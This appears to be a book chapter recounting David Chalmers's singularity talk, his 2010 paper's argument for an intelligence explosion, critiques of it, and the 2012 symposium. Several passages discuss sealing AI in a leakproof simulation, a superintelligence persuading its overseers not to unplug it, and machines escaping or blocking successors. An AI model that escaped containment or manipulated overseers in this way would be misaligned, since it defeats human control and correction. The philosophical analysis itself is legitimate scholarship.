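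According to Fox, Chalmers saw three choices if superintelligence emerged inside the simulation: pull the plug, which might or might not be genocide, live alongside the machines as a lower form of life, or join them. Chalmers chose to join them, which meant uploading and then enhancing ourselves. He recommended uploading gradually, by replacing one neuron at a time with a digital equivalent while the person stayed awake, so that there was no moment at which one mind stopped and another began. Fox wondered why a superior intelligence would want to merge with a species as greedy and warlike as ours. A similar question applies to living alongside the machines, since they would have to allow it.

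Chalmers did not expect to live long enough to be uploaded, but he suggested that a superintelligence might use scans, writings, recordings and other surviving traces to reconstruct someone who had died, and then run the result on a computer. On what he called the optimistic view, the person would experience this as waking from a long nap.

As Wood listened, he kept thinking that our own universe might be a simulation of this kind. Brown thought the argument could be used against that idea. If our world is simulated, then we are somebody's AI, and according to the second premise, AI+ follows AI within years. Humans have been around for a very long time without producing AI+, so we are probably not simulated. Chalmers answered that the years in the premise are years outside the simulation, where what seems a long time to us might take a few seconds. Brown conceded that we still cannot be sure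 we are not in the Matrix.

### How the audience took it

Wood, who was active in the British transhumanist movement, named Chalmers the star speaker of the day and said the talk had made him "sit bolt upright". His sympathies made him likely to enjoy it, so the praise from Schulman, who had written an essay arguing that minds are not like computers, carries more weight. In his round-up for The New Atlantis, Schulman called it "far and away the best talk of the day" because it went straight to the questions that determine whether a singularity will happen. When the Institute put the videos online in November, he listed it in The New Atlantis as one of the best three.

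Schulman also found Chalmers's remarks on ethics "rather suspect" but did not say why. Martin Budden, one of Wood's readers, gave reasons for his own objections. He thought it repugnant to cage intelligent beings and destroy the undesirable ones, and he doubted that the cage would hold, since clever inhabitants would wonder where they came from and work it out. He also thought the plan would backfire, because machines that grew up in a sealed world would see us as their jailers, while machines that grew up among people might regard us as rather dim parents and feel some affection for us. Another reader pointed out that a virtual world complicated enough to evolve a mind would need constant maintenance from outside, and that ordinary programs can often detect when they are running inside a simulated computer.

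In *David Chalmers*, an attendee raised a different worry. He liked the plan for isolating AI, calling it the most concrete proposal for a safe intelligence explosion that he had heard. But he thought Chalmers seemed to assume that something can be more intelligent than a human, when human level might be the limit.

Khan was less impressed than the others and preferred Jürgen Schmidhuber's talk on why people enjoy art and jokes. He found Chalmers funny, and noted that Chalmers "admitted he was an outsider" and played with his hosts' assumptions. During a break, Schulman saw Chalmers and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter answering conferencegoers' questions, and posted a picture of them in his live blog for The New Atlantis.

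### Pigliucci's attack

A few weeks after the Summit, Chalmers repeated the talk to philosophers at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. One of them was Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher of science who had started out as an evolutionary biologist. The next day he published a scathing account on his blog, saying that Chalmers read too much science fiction and that performances like this gave philosophy a bad name. He also made fun of Chalmers's haircut. Some of his objections are good, and Chalmers had already answered a few of them in the talk.

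Pigliucci first objected to Chalmers's use of extrapolation. He understood Chalmers to be arguing that computers have become much more powerful and that this trend will continue until intelligence explodes. Pigliucci wrote that extending a trend is a bad way to predict anything unless you understand what is causing it, and that nobody understands the causes of intelligence. When he raised this with Chalmers, Chalmers denied having used the word "extrapolation", but several colleagues later assured Pigliucci that Chalmers had used it repeatedly.

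Brown replied in *The Singularity, Again* that he could not remember whether Chalmers had used the word, but was sure that the argument did not need it, because the argument rests on evolution having produced human intelligence, not on the past successes of computing. The published paper supports Brown. In it Chalmers writes that the main obstacle to AI is finding the right software, and that hardware trends are therefore not a good guide to when AI will arrive. Pigliucci's objection does apply to Kurzweil's dates and to the speed explosion.

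Pigliucci also complained that Chalmers would not define his terms, a serious fault in a philosophy talk. By Wood's account, Chalmers had at least defined AI+ and AI++ at the Summit by comparing them with human beings, but he had not said what intelligence was, which left the comparisons unclear. When Pigliucci and others pressed him, he said that the argument needed only some quantity, which he called G, that was connected to a range of cognitive abilities. He admitted that the idea needed more work. Pigliucci thought this answer was evasive, and it was thin, though Chalmers gave it on the spot. A section of the paper develops the idea further by dropping general intelligence and requiring only some ability that helps its possessor create systems with more of the same ability.

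Pigliucci then accused Chalmers of shifting the burden of proof. He said Chalmers gave no reasons for his premises and merely remarked that if AI is possible, there is no reason to think AI+ is not. This is wrong about the first premise, which Chalmers supported by appealing to evolution. Chalmers also offered some support for the second. He objected to copying brains because a copy could not easily be improved, whereas evolution can be left running after it reaches human level. The charge is strongest against the third premise. Slightly surpassing humans does not show that machines will go far past them, and eyewitness accounts of the Summit talk record little support for that step. In the paper, Chalmers supports it with the proportionality thesis, which critics have attacked ever since and which holds that a gain in intelligence brings at least an equal gain in the ability to design intelligent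 systems.

Pigliucci's objection about the defeaters sounds the most damaging. Asked what they were, Chalmers said something like anything that people or nature might put in the way. Pigliucci wrote that the argument then amounts only to the claim that AI++ will come unless it doesn't. He would be right if a defeater were anything that makes the conclusion false, but Chalmers meant something narrower, which he makes explicit in the paper: a defeater stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have. Examples include a nuclear war, a law against the research, and the machines deciding not to build successors, a possibility that Fox had already noted at the Summit. A reader who thinks that no machine can be more intelligent than a person is denying a premise, not pointing to a defeater. The paper also classifies defeaters, as Pigliucci had asked, with disasters and resource shortages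 in one group and unwillingness or deliberate prevention in the other.

Pigliucci also suspected that the human brain does not work by algorithms, at least not the way computer programs do, which would explain why decades of AI research had achieved so little. But he insisted that he was no mystic and that intelligence results from the activity of a physical brain. Chalmers's reply to Penrose and Dreyfus therefore also applies to Pigliucci's argument.

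Pigliucci asked why nobody would simply unplug the computer to keep machines from escaping their virtual world. Chalmers had considered that option at the Summit. Unplugging works if the people in charge notice the danger in time and still want to shut the computer down. The leakproof rules existed because a superintelligence might persuade them not to.

### The lecture tour

Chalmers gave the talk repeatedly over the following months. In a footnote to the paper, he thanks audiences at West Point, the City University of New York, New York University, Delhi, the Australian National University, Tucson, Oxford and the University of New South Wales. By January 2010, when he spoke at the "From Experience to Thought" conference in New Delhi, he had dropped simulation from the title and was calling the talk "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". He gave it in April at the consciousness conference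 in Tucson and in July at the annual meeting of the Australasian Association of Philosophy. These were ordinary academic events, and most of the audience would have had no previous interest in the singularity.

Chalmers put a draft online about two weeks before the Tucson conference, describing it as the written version of his Summit talk. The blog post *David Chalmers* (2010) reproduces his announcement but calls the singularity idea "a load of crap". Chalmers said the draft was probably the first time he had written at any length about personal identity, a subject he had avoided because it confused him too much. He asked for comments because he was "still an amateur on these topics".

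Two philosophers commented on the paper in a seminar at New York University. Jesse Prinz argued that human extinction was more likely than a singularity, and suggested as possible causes aliens, a pandemic, a scientific experiment gone wrong, and a depressed teenager with a miniature nuclear bomb. These are all defeaters in Chalmers's sense, so they don't affect his argument, but they show how much the condition "absent defeaters" can exclude that matters for predicting what will happen. Prinz also thought we could never find out whether an uploaded copy of a person was conscious, because a copy that worked the same way would say it was conscious whether or not it was. Brown suggested a free trial, in which people would upload themselves, examine their experiences carefully, and then return to their brains and report what they remembered. Prinz did not accept even that as good evidence, because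 the memories might be false.

Ned Block, whose talking machine had shown that good conversation need not involve intelligence, made a short comment that bears more directly on the explosion. Human intelligence, he said, might be a "bag of tricks", a collection of separate abilities with no underlying capacity that could explode. If he is right, a machine might get better at chess, grammar and recognising faces without getting any better at building machines. Chalmers's section on G tries to avoid this problem. The abilities need not have anything in common, as long as one of them can be used to increase itself and improvements in it tend to bring improvements in others, though Block could still deny that any ability meets these conditions.

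Chalmers gave the John Locke Lectures in Oxford that year, and on 10 May he spoke there on the singularity. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics hosted the talk. In the abstract, Chalmers asked whether the systems in a world after the singularity would be conscious and, at the end, whether we could be among them.

The footnote also thanks six people for comments on the paper. Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar worked for the Singularity Institute. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, later wrote one of the critical commentaries. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, had spoken at the same Summit. Douglas Hofstadter had known Chalmers since Chalmers was a student. The only philosopher was Ole Koksvik, then a doctoral student in Canberra. Philosophers contributed more to the paper through the seminars and lectures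 than through written comments.

### What changed on the way to print

The paper follows nearly the same order as the talk, beginning with the argument, then turning to how to get a good outcome, and then to uploading. Most of the new material strengthens the argument where the New York audiences had challenged it. Chalmers also changed his mind about some things, or at least put them very differently.

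Chalmers expected human-level AI sooner in the paper than he had in the talk. At the Summit he spoke of centuries, and afterwards of 3,000 years. In the paper he still uses centuries as the cautious reading of his first premise, and he says he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he puts the chance of its arriving before 2100 at over one half.

In the talk, Chalmers had set brain emulation aside as a dead end for anyone who wanted to go beyond human intelligence. In the paper, he uses it in his opening argument that human-level AI is possible: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it, and the result would be AI. He still thinks emulation is hard to extend, so he looks to other methods for going beyond the human level. Evolution is no longer his favourite method, partly because creatures shaped by a struggle to survive may care mostly about themselves,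 and their makers would not be setting their values directly.

The largest change concerns the leakproof world. At the Summit it was a safeguard, and Wood came away thinking that people could safely watch the simulated beings as long as nothing leaked in. In the paper Chalmers gives more attention to information coming out. A simulated world that sent out no information would be perfectly secure but useless, since nobody would learn anything from it. Once people can observe the machines, the machines can affect people, and a superintelligence that wants to get out "almost certainly will". Chalmers therefore calls a leakproof singularity an unattainable ideal, though he still recommends virtual worlds as a precaution in the early stages, when the machines are less capable and people can study how they behave. Three days after the talk, Darren Reynolds, one of Wood's readers, remarked that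 a leakproof simulation would be pointless and that this had been more or less Chalmers's point. If so, Chalmers already had this doubt in October, but neither Wood nor Fox understood him that way.

The paper appeared later in 2010 in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, an unlikely place for an article about superintelligent machines, since only its last part is about consciousness. But the journal had published Chalmers's paper setting out the hard problem in 1995, and had then given four special issues to replies. The book that collected them contained 26 replies, followed by his response. His singularity paper would also receive 26 replies.

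## The 2010 argument for an intelligence explosion

At the centre of the paper, Chalmers reduces Good's argument to two premises. There will be machines more intelligent than any human being, and if there are, there will be machines far more intelligent than those. He then splits the first of these in two, which gives the three premises of the Summit talk:

1. Before long there will be AI, absent defeaters.
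2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

AI here means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. An AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and an AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" covers all three steps together, so it also means within centuries, give or take a century. Chalmers thought it reasonable to expect the second and third steps to take only years, and noted that some people would say days. He used the looser limits because they are easier to defend, and he thought a conclusion about the next few centuries was still interesting.

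Speed does not count as intelligence in this argument. A machine that thought exactly like an average person, only a thousand times faster, would be AI but not AI+.

The phrase "absent defeaters" also connects ability to action. Most of the reasoning concerns what people and machines will be able to do, and they may not do everything they can. Chalmers therefore assumes that anyone who can do a thing will do it if they want to enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. He admits that the line between a bad circumstance and a missing ability is blurry. For example, too little energy to build the next machine could equally count as a defeater or as a lack of ability to build it.

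### Reaching human level

Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. The emulation argument has premises of its own:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour approximately. Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that every organ seems to consist of parts that obey laws and affect one another in lawful ways, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. The third premise is close to true by definition, since the emulation would behave roughly as a person does and he has already stipulated that intelligence is a matter of behaviour.

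The second premise is the weakest. Chalmers supports it by arguing that people can simulate physical processes as closely as they like, so they can simulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. But this shows only that emulation is possible in principle. Simulating a brain particle by particle would take an impractical amount of computing, so whether emulation comes "before long" depends on whether some coarser level, such as the neuron, is detailed enough. On that question he can only point to steady progress in biology and computing, with no obvious limit. Centuries is therefore a much safer estimate than decades, and he remarks that most neuroscientists seemed to find Kurzweil's dates for brain emulation too optimistic.

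Chalmers reuses the evolutionary argument from his Summit talk, that evolution produced intelligence without any foresight, so people should be able to do it too. An opponent could answer that evolution had supernatural help, needed a history too complicated to repeat, or got extraordinarily lucky. Chalmers responds by inserting the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises. The first premise is then that evolution produced intelligence mechanically and nonmiraculously, and the second is that if it did, people can too. Anyone who believes in intervention or enormous luck now has to deny the first premise openly.

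Luck is harder to rule out than intervention. Intelligence may hardly ever evolve, and we would still find it on our own planet, because only planets with intelligent life have anyone to observe it. Two commentators raised this objection in 2012, and Chalmers responded by making the evolutionary argument secondary and supporting the premise mainly with emulation.

Neither argument shows which method will work first. Chalmers lists brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming, which means writing the whole program by hand. He doubts only direct programming. He acknowledges that every method had disappointed its pioneers, and he quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "A year spent in artificial intelligence is enough to make one believe in God." He adds that many of the pioneers' predictions had not been obviously unreasonable when they made them.

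That record explains why he named later dates than the singularity's advocates. He thought human-level AI would be a surprise before 2040 but was more likely than not by 2100, and these estimates now look cautious. In November 2026 the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated the odds of AI that outdoes every human expert before 2029, which in Chalmers's terms would be AI+. Kokotajlo put the odds above 50 per cent and Erdil at around 20 per cent (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Even Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

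### From AI to AI+

It is natural to think that the second premise needs no argument, since every computer product is soon obsolete and a better one replaces it. Chalmers starts from that thought but then asks what it depends on. His answer is that it depends on the method, and he calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. The argument then runs:

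1. If there is AI, it will come from an extendible method.
2. If AI comes from an extendible method, people will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will yield AI+.

Having children already produces human-level intelligence, but the method is not extendible. As Chalmers points out, better sex does not lead to cleverer babies. He had said at the Summit that brain emulation has the same defect, because even a perfect copy is no more intelligent than the original.

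Emulation could still help people find an extendible method. They could run emulated researchers on fast hardware or in large groups, alter the emulations to see what made them cleverer, or learn from them how thinking works. So Chalmers needs only that an extendible method will follow soon if the first AI does not come from one. He thinks the other three methods probably are extendible. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and people who had built human-level AI by machine learning or artificial evolution could improve the algorithm or run the process for longer.

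The third step does not quite follow from the definition of "extendible", though Chalmers says that both it and the second step follow immediately. By definition, an extendible method yields systems more intelligent than the first one, but the first AI may be only as intelligent as an average person, and an AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent person who exists. One easy improvement might cover only a small part of that distance, so the method has to stay easy to improve across the whole upper half of the human range. This is a modest requirement, and Chalmers wrote in 2012 that the premise needs only a small, finite amount of extendibility.

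The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected to this part of the paper. As quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he argued that Chalmers confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence, and gave Chalmers's sentence about improving a learning algorithm as an example. But in that sentence people improve the algorithm, and by getting the machine to human level they have already shown that they can. Walsh's distinction matters for the third premise, where the machines have to make the improvements.

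An opponent of the second premise could argue that human intelligence is at a limit. Perhaps nothing can be much more intelligent than a person, or there is no easy way to get from minds like ours to more intelligent ones, or we can create intelligence only up to our own level. Chalmers thinks all of these would be odd coincidences. The last would be less odd for methods that copy people, since they have a reason to stop at human level. This is why emulation fails the test, and the same worry applies to any learning system that only imitates us.

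People might also reach AI+ without first building AI, by enhancing their own brains through genetics, drugs, surgery, implants or education, or by surrounding themselves with better tools. In 1998 Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark had argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. To fit enhanced people into the argument, Chalmers measures human intelligence by today's standards and counts as artificial anyone whose thinking relies partly on nonbiological parts. Enhanced people might then find further enhancements that we could not, and so start an explosion. He expects this to be a first stage at best, since brain tissue is slow and the brain's architecture probably limits what it can do.

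### From AI+ to AI++

Chalmers rebuilds Good's reasoning for the third premise as a mathematical induction, a form of proof that establishes the first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, who may be a person or a machine. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them, and say that one system is significantly more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. An AIₙ₊₁ is an AI that an AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than its creator. The argument is then:

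1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every *n* above zero, if there is an AIₙ then, absent defeaters, there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be AI++.

The first step is true by definition. The second depends on a substantive claim, that a machine significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could. Suppose human designers score 100 on some scale and the best machine they can build scores 110, so that δ is 10. Because that machine is 10 points ahead of the designers, the best machine it can build will be at least 10 points ahead of the best they can build, and so will score at least 120. That machine can build one that scores at least 130, and so on.

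Good's version leaves the size of each step open, and the fixed δ closes that gap. One commentator objected in 2012 that a series of ever smaller gains would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series by requiring every gain to be at least δ. The objection is still a good reason to doubt that each machine can achieve such a gain, but it does not show that the argument is invalid.

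A critic might also say that ten points matter less as the scores rise, so no number of such steps adds up to superintelligence. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio instead and defining AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. The scores then run 100, 110, 121, 133.1, with each gain larger than the last.

The second step depends on the proportionality thesis. If it is true, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator can build machines 10 per cent more intelligent than any its creator could build. Chalmers describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument, and in 2012 he was a little disappointed that no commentator had focused on it.

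Chalmers defends the thesis briefly. He argues that a 10 per cent gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, so the next generation might well gain more than 10 per cent. Even among humans, he adds, small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing important.

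The example only weakly supports a claim about proportions, because nobody knows how much more intelligent Turing was than an average person, or how to express the difference between a computer and nothing as a ratio. In *Summary*, a short account of an article by the philosopher David Thorstad, Harris reports Thorstad's objection that the example shows at most that the thesis holds at one point, while the explosion requires it to hold at every point. Thorstad also thinks Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and did not design the first computer.

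### How the gains add up

Take first the case in which the thesis holds and every machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, so that δ, as a ratio, is 1.1. After *n* generations the machines are 1.1ⁿ times as intelligent as the people who started the series. They double their lead roughly every seven generations. To find when they reach a hundred times the starting level, divide the logarithm of 100 by the logarithm of 1.1, which gives 48.3. The forty-eighth machine is about 97 times as intelligent as its first designers and the forty-ninth about 107 times, so a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations. The number depends heavily on the size of the gain:

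| Gain per generation | Generations for a hundredfold rise | Generations for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 463 | 695 |
| 10% | 49 | 73 |
| 50% | 12 | 18 |
| 100% | 7 | 10 |

Now suppose the thesis fails in the way that Chalmers himself uses as an illustration, with a 10 per cent gain followed by 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, each half the last:

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.214

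The second machine is 15.5 per cent more intelligent than the people who built the first, the third 18.4 per cent and the fourth just under 20 per cent. The series levels off at about 21 per cent. Both cases begin with the same machine, 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, so nobody could tell from that machine alone which series it belonged to.

Machine intelligence can grow without limit even if each generation gains less than the last, provided the gains shrink slowly enough. If the first gain were 10 per cent and later gains were a half, a third, a quarter of that and so on, the machines would eventually pass every finite level, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses gains that shrink in this way to show how little each step has to add for growth to be unbounded. But with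 these gains, a hundredfold rise would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, which is more than a hundred times the age of the universe even at one generation a second. The proportionality thesis is therefore stronger than unlimited growth requires, but something close to it has to be true for the growth to matter in practice.

Chalmers says it would be enough for the thesis to hold for just one type of system that we could build and that could keep building systems of its own type, and only for a limited number of steps, such as a hundred. If AI++ is defined as a hundred times human intelligence, as he suggests, a hundred steps are enough only if each gain is at least 4.7 per cent.

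The induction also leaves out time. Chalmers assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain, so each step after the first will be quick. At two years a generation, 49 generations would take 98 years, which is barely "within decades". At one month a generation, they would take about four years. If the first generation took two years and the machines doubled their speed each time, as in the combined speed and intelligence explosion that Chalmers describes in his introduction, all 49 would take less than four years. Ord shows that, however large the gains are, growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero fast enough. Chalmers's conclusion still holds, since superintelligence does not require infinite growth, but his time limit depends on how long it takes to design, build and train each machine.

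### The explosion without "intelligence"

So far the argument has assumed that intelligence is a single quantity, measurable in any system, including machines. Many psychologists accept such a quantity in humans, called general intelligence or *g*, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Critics reply that *g* is a statistical artefact, or that the pattern need not hold in machines. In New York, Massimo Pigliucci had pressed Chalmers for a definition, but Chalmers had only sketched an answer involving a quantity called G.

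In the paper, Chalmers answers with a version of the argument that does not use the notion of intelligence. It requires a cognitive capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at creating systems with more G. People must also be able to create a system with more G than they have, and G must correlate with some other capacity, H, that we care about. He suggests programming ability as a candidate for G and some particular kind of reasoning for H. Better programmers can write programs that are better at programming, and he says it is not unreasonable to expect reasoning to improve along with programming ability.

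In the formal version of the argument, G assigns a positive number to every system, and a system's G′ is the highest G of any system it can create. If G is a violin maker's skill, G′ is the skill of the best apprentice the maker could train. G *strictly tracks* G′ if, whenever one system has a higher G than another, its G′ is higher by at least the same ratio. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if our G′ is greater than our G and G strictly tracks G′ in every system that descends from us through a line of creators, each with a higher G than the last.

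Let AI₀ now be human beings, let AI₁ be a system with more G that we are able to create, and let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. Because AI₁ has δ times as much G as we have, strict tracking means that it has at least δ times as much G′:

G′(AI₁) ≥ δ·G′(AI₀) ≥ δ·G(AI₁)

The second inequality holds because we created AI₁, so the best we can create is at least as good as AI₁. It follows that AI₁ is able to create a system AI₂ with at least δ times its own G. The same reasoning applies to AI₂, and to every system after it, so for every *n*:

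G(AIₙ₊₁) ≥ δ·G(AIₙ)

After *n* generations, G is at least δⁿ times its human level, so a hundredfold rise takes at most log_δ 100 generations, rounded up. When δ is 1.1, that is 49 generations.

The argument requires a weaker connection between G and H. G *loosely tracks* H if H passes any level you like once G is high enough. If so, an explosion in G brings one in H, though perhaps a slow one. In Chalmers's example, H rises a hundredfold only when G has risen a thousandfold, which would take 73 generations at 10 per cent each. H could grow much more slowly and still meet the condition. If it gained one point each time G rose tenfold, each point would take about 24 generations.

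This version gives Chalmers an answer to critics, such as Ned Block, who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. It also merges the first two premises of the original argument into the claim that we can create something with more G than we have. Such a system might be excellent at programming and very bad at everything else, so the explosion could begin before there is AI in the full sense. Chalmers notes that it could in principle begin even below the human level, with any system able to improve itself, although he thinks humans are the clearest case of a system that can start the process.

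Defining self-amplification this way makes the proof very easy, because a self-amplifying capacity then grows by at least a fixed ratio every generation almost by definition. The difficulty is finding such a capacity. Chalmers offers programming ability as a plausible candidate, but he has no measurements showing that programmers who are 10 per cent better write programs that are 10 per cent better at programming, and he does not explain what such a percentage would mean. The choice of measure matters, as he admits when he writes that an argument which succeeds on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it.

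The case of steady 10 per cent gains illustrates the problem. If the same machines are graded on a logarithmic scale, where human designers score 1 and every tenfold increase adds a point, the forty-ninth machine, which was 107 times as intelligent as the human designers, scores about 3. Each generation adds the same 0.04 points, a shrinking fraction of the total, so the proportionality thesis fails even though the machines have not changed. Reaching a score of 100 would take nearly 2,400 generations. Ord points out that such scales are used in practice. Chess ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so steady progress in rating points is exponential progress in the odds of winning.

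Chalmers replies that the argument should use only measures that match our intuitive sense of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to mean what it seems to mean. We can intuitively rank a mouse, an average person and Turing, but we cannot easily say whether Turing was twice as intelligent as the average person or 5 per cent more so. IQ scores don't help, because they show where people stand relative to one another, and someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. It may be better to ask what the machines can do, as the comparison with the mouse suggests, but then the 49 generations are only an illustration. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who had commented on a draft, found the manoeuvre with G clever and mostly agreed with it, but complained that it does not show what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would look like or what it means for their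 intelligence to explode (Hutter 2012, *Can Intelligence Explode?*).

### Obstacles

Chalmers uses the formal version to sort the ways an explosion might fail to happen into three kinds of obstacle. With a structural obstacle, there is no self-amplifying capacity. With a correlation obstacle, there is such a capacity, but increasing it does not increase anything we care about. With a manifestation obstacle, the capacities exist but go unused because of a defeater.

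One structural obstacle could be a limit on intelligence. Physics and the theory of computation may well impose one, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to stop just below it. Another is that greater intelligence might be possible, but humans might not be intelligent enough to create it. Chalmers replies that the arguments for the first two premises already give some reason to think we can, at least for abilities such as programming.

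Diminishing returns worry Chalmers more, and he calls them perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He defends the proportionality thesis and adds, as a fallback, that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion. That is probably true, but it falls short of his original conclusion, because he had stipulated that speed alone does not count as intelligence. A machine slightly more intelligent than a person and a million times faster would therefore be AI+, not AI++.

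Another version of the worry is that if each generation makes only minor changes to the last design, the machines might get stuck on a small hill, a design that no minor change improves even though much better designs exist. Chalmers thinks this unlikely because designs can vary in so many ways that there will usually be some path upward. Designers can also skip the small steps and go straight to a promising kind of design that is very different from the current one, which he calls "hill-leaping". He concedes that both methods may fail to reach some kinds of mind, and compares these to inaccessible cardinals, infinite numbers so large that mathematicians cannot get to them from smaller ones by the usual operations.

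Correlation obstacles arise because most of the capacities that matter to us do not amplify themselves. We care whether machines could do science, make weapons, take over the world, bring about peace or be happy, but a machine that is good at these things is not necessarily good at building machines that are better at them. An explosion in programming ability might not improve these other capacities. Programming ability seems more plausibly connected to science than to happiness, and to calculation than to wisdom.

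Chalmers answers that the explosive capacity need not bring H itself, as long as it brings the ability to create systems with H. A brilliant but miserable designer of minds could still design happy ones if it chose to, either as its successors or in addition to them. He adds that the capacities need to go together in only one type of system. He still regards the extent of the correlation as an open question, and says only that he suspects enough capacities will be correlated to make the explosion interesting.

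Chalmers considers the manifestation obstacles the most serious. Some come from circumstances, such as a world war or a nanotechnology accident, and he says he cannot exclude either. Machines might cause such a disaster themselves. Resources could also run out, as they do in most feedback loops in nature. Bacteria in a dish, for example, keep doubling until they have eaten the food. He expects foreseeable energy sources to last for many generations of AI+, and he expects the machines to find more.

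Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were unwillingness and prevention. He gave no separate argument for this ranking, which he reached mostly by elimination after finding reasons to doubt that the other obstacles would be decisive. He described several ways this could happen. As human-level AI came closer, most people might decide they did not want it. Governments might use laws, money or force to stop it. The machines might not want successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they were intelligent enough to see that a more intelligent successor might not be good for them. They might also stop other machines from building any. Hutter agreed that disinclination was the most likely defeater, though he thought it "not very" likely.

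Chalmers doubted that prevention could last indefinitely, and he cited an exchange at the West Point military academy as a reason. He asked cadets and staff whether the American government might try to stop AI research because of the danger of an explosion. They agreed that it would not, because holding back would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

A believer in the singularity might say that a single AI+ that strongly wanted to create a greater one would be enough, even if others were generally reluctant. Chalmers thinks this may be right if that machine is the first AI+. If others came before it, they might control it and block the path to AI++. The outcome would then depend on the earlier machines' motives and power, which he does not claim to be able to predict.

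## The 2012 symposium and the explosion argument

At the "end of consciousness" party that closed the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, Chalmers and Uziel Awret discussed the lecture Chalmers had just given on the singularity and agreed that it would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret became the guest editor and sought commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, science-fiction writers, futurists, cognitive scientists and biologists. Other authors submitted pieces uninvited. The journal published them all in two double issues, one early in 2012 and the other later that year.

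The journal publishes scientists and humanities scholars alongside philosophers, and Awret describes its credo as exploring controversies in the sciences and the humanities. Most of its contributors did not write in the premise-by-premise style of Chalmers's article, which the journal did not require.

### Who took which side

In his reply to the commentators, Chalmers counted 26 articles by 28 authors, including nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, a physicist, an economist, a neuroscientist, a psychiatrist and two writers. By his count, about four articles said the singularity was likely, about eleven leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were thoroughly sceptical. He did not classify the remaining article, by Richard Brown, which was about consciousness.

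Sorting the authors by profession gives a clearer picture:

| Attitude to the singularity | Philosophers | AI researchers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Sympathetic | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mildly sceptical | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sceptical | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Not classified | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Chalmers's group of philosophers included none of the four outright advocates and only one of the seven firm sceptics. AI researchers, who might have been expected to know best, disagreed much more sharply. These numbers can't be read as a poll, since Awret had invited many of the authors. The five sympathetic philosophers also tell us little about the explosion argument, because three of them wrote mainly about personal identity and a fourth, Eric Steinhart, about theology. Only three of the nine philosophers (Nick Bostrom, Selmer Bringsjord and Jesse Prinz) wrote mainly about whether there would be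 a singularity. Chalmers had succeeded in his aim of interesting philosophers in the subject, but most of them wrote about questions that already belonged to philosophy.

Some of the other pieces had less to do with the argument. Damien Broderick, a writer, surveyed science fiction about superhuman minds. Chalmers noticed that hardly any of the stories involve machines that design better machines. The closest is John Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), in which people at war with invading aliens build systems that design ever smarter systems until they can win. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan imagined superintelligent beings who had outgrown philosophical questions. Chalmers remarked that these beings seemed to hold the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan liked best, and that by the same reasoning AI++ systems would certainly be dualists.

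Two of the advocates offered arguments of their own. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable. He held that a universe that expanded forever would violate quantum mechanics, so ours must eventually collapse. The collapse would violate the second law of thermodynamics unless the universe went through an infinite series of violent distortions, which only an intelligence could bring about. No carbon-based life could survive the conditions, so the intelligence must be artificial. Chalmers did not feel qualified to judge the physics, though he expected most physicists to question several steps. He pointed out that even if Tipler were right about the physics, the intelligence might be natural but not carbon-based, or artificial but no more intelligent than a person.

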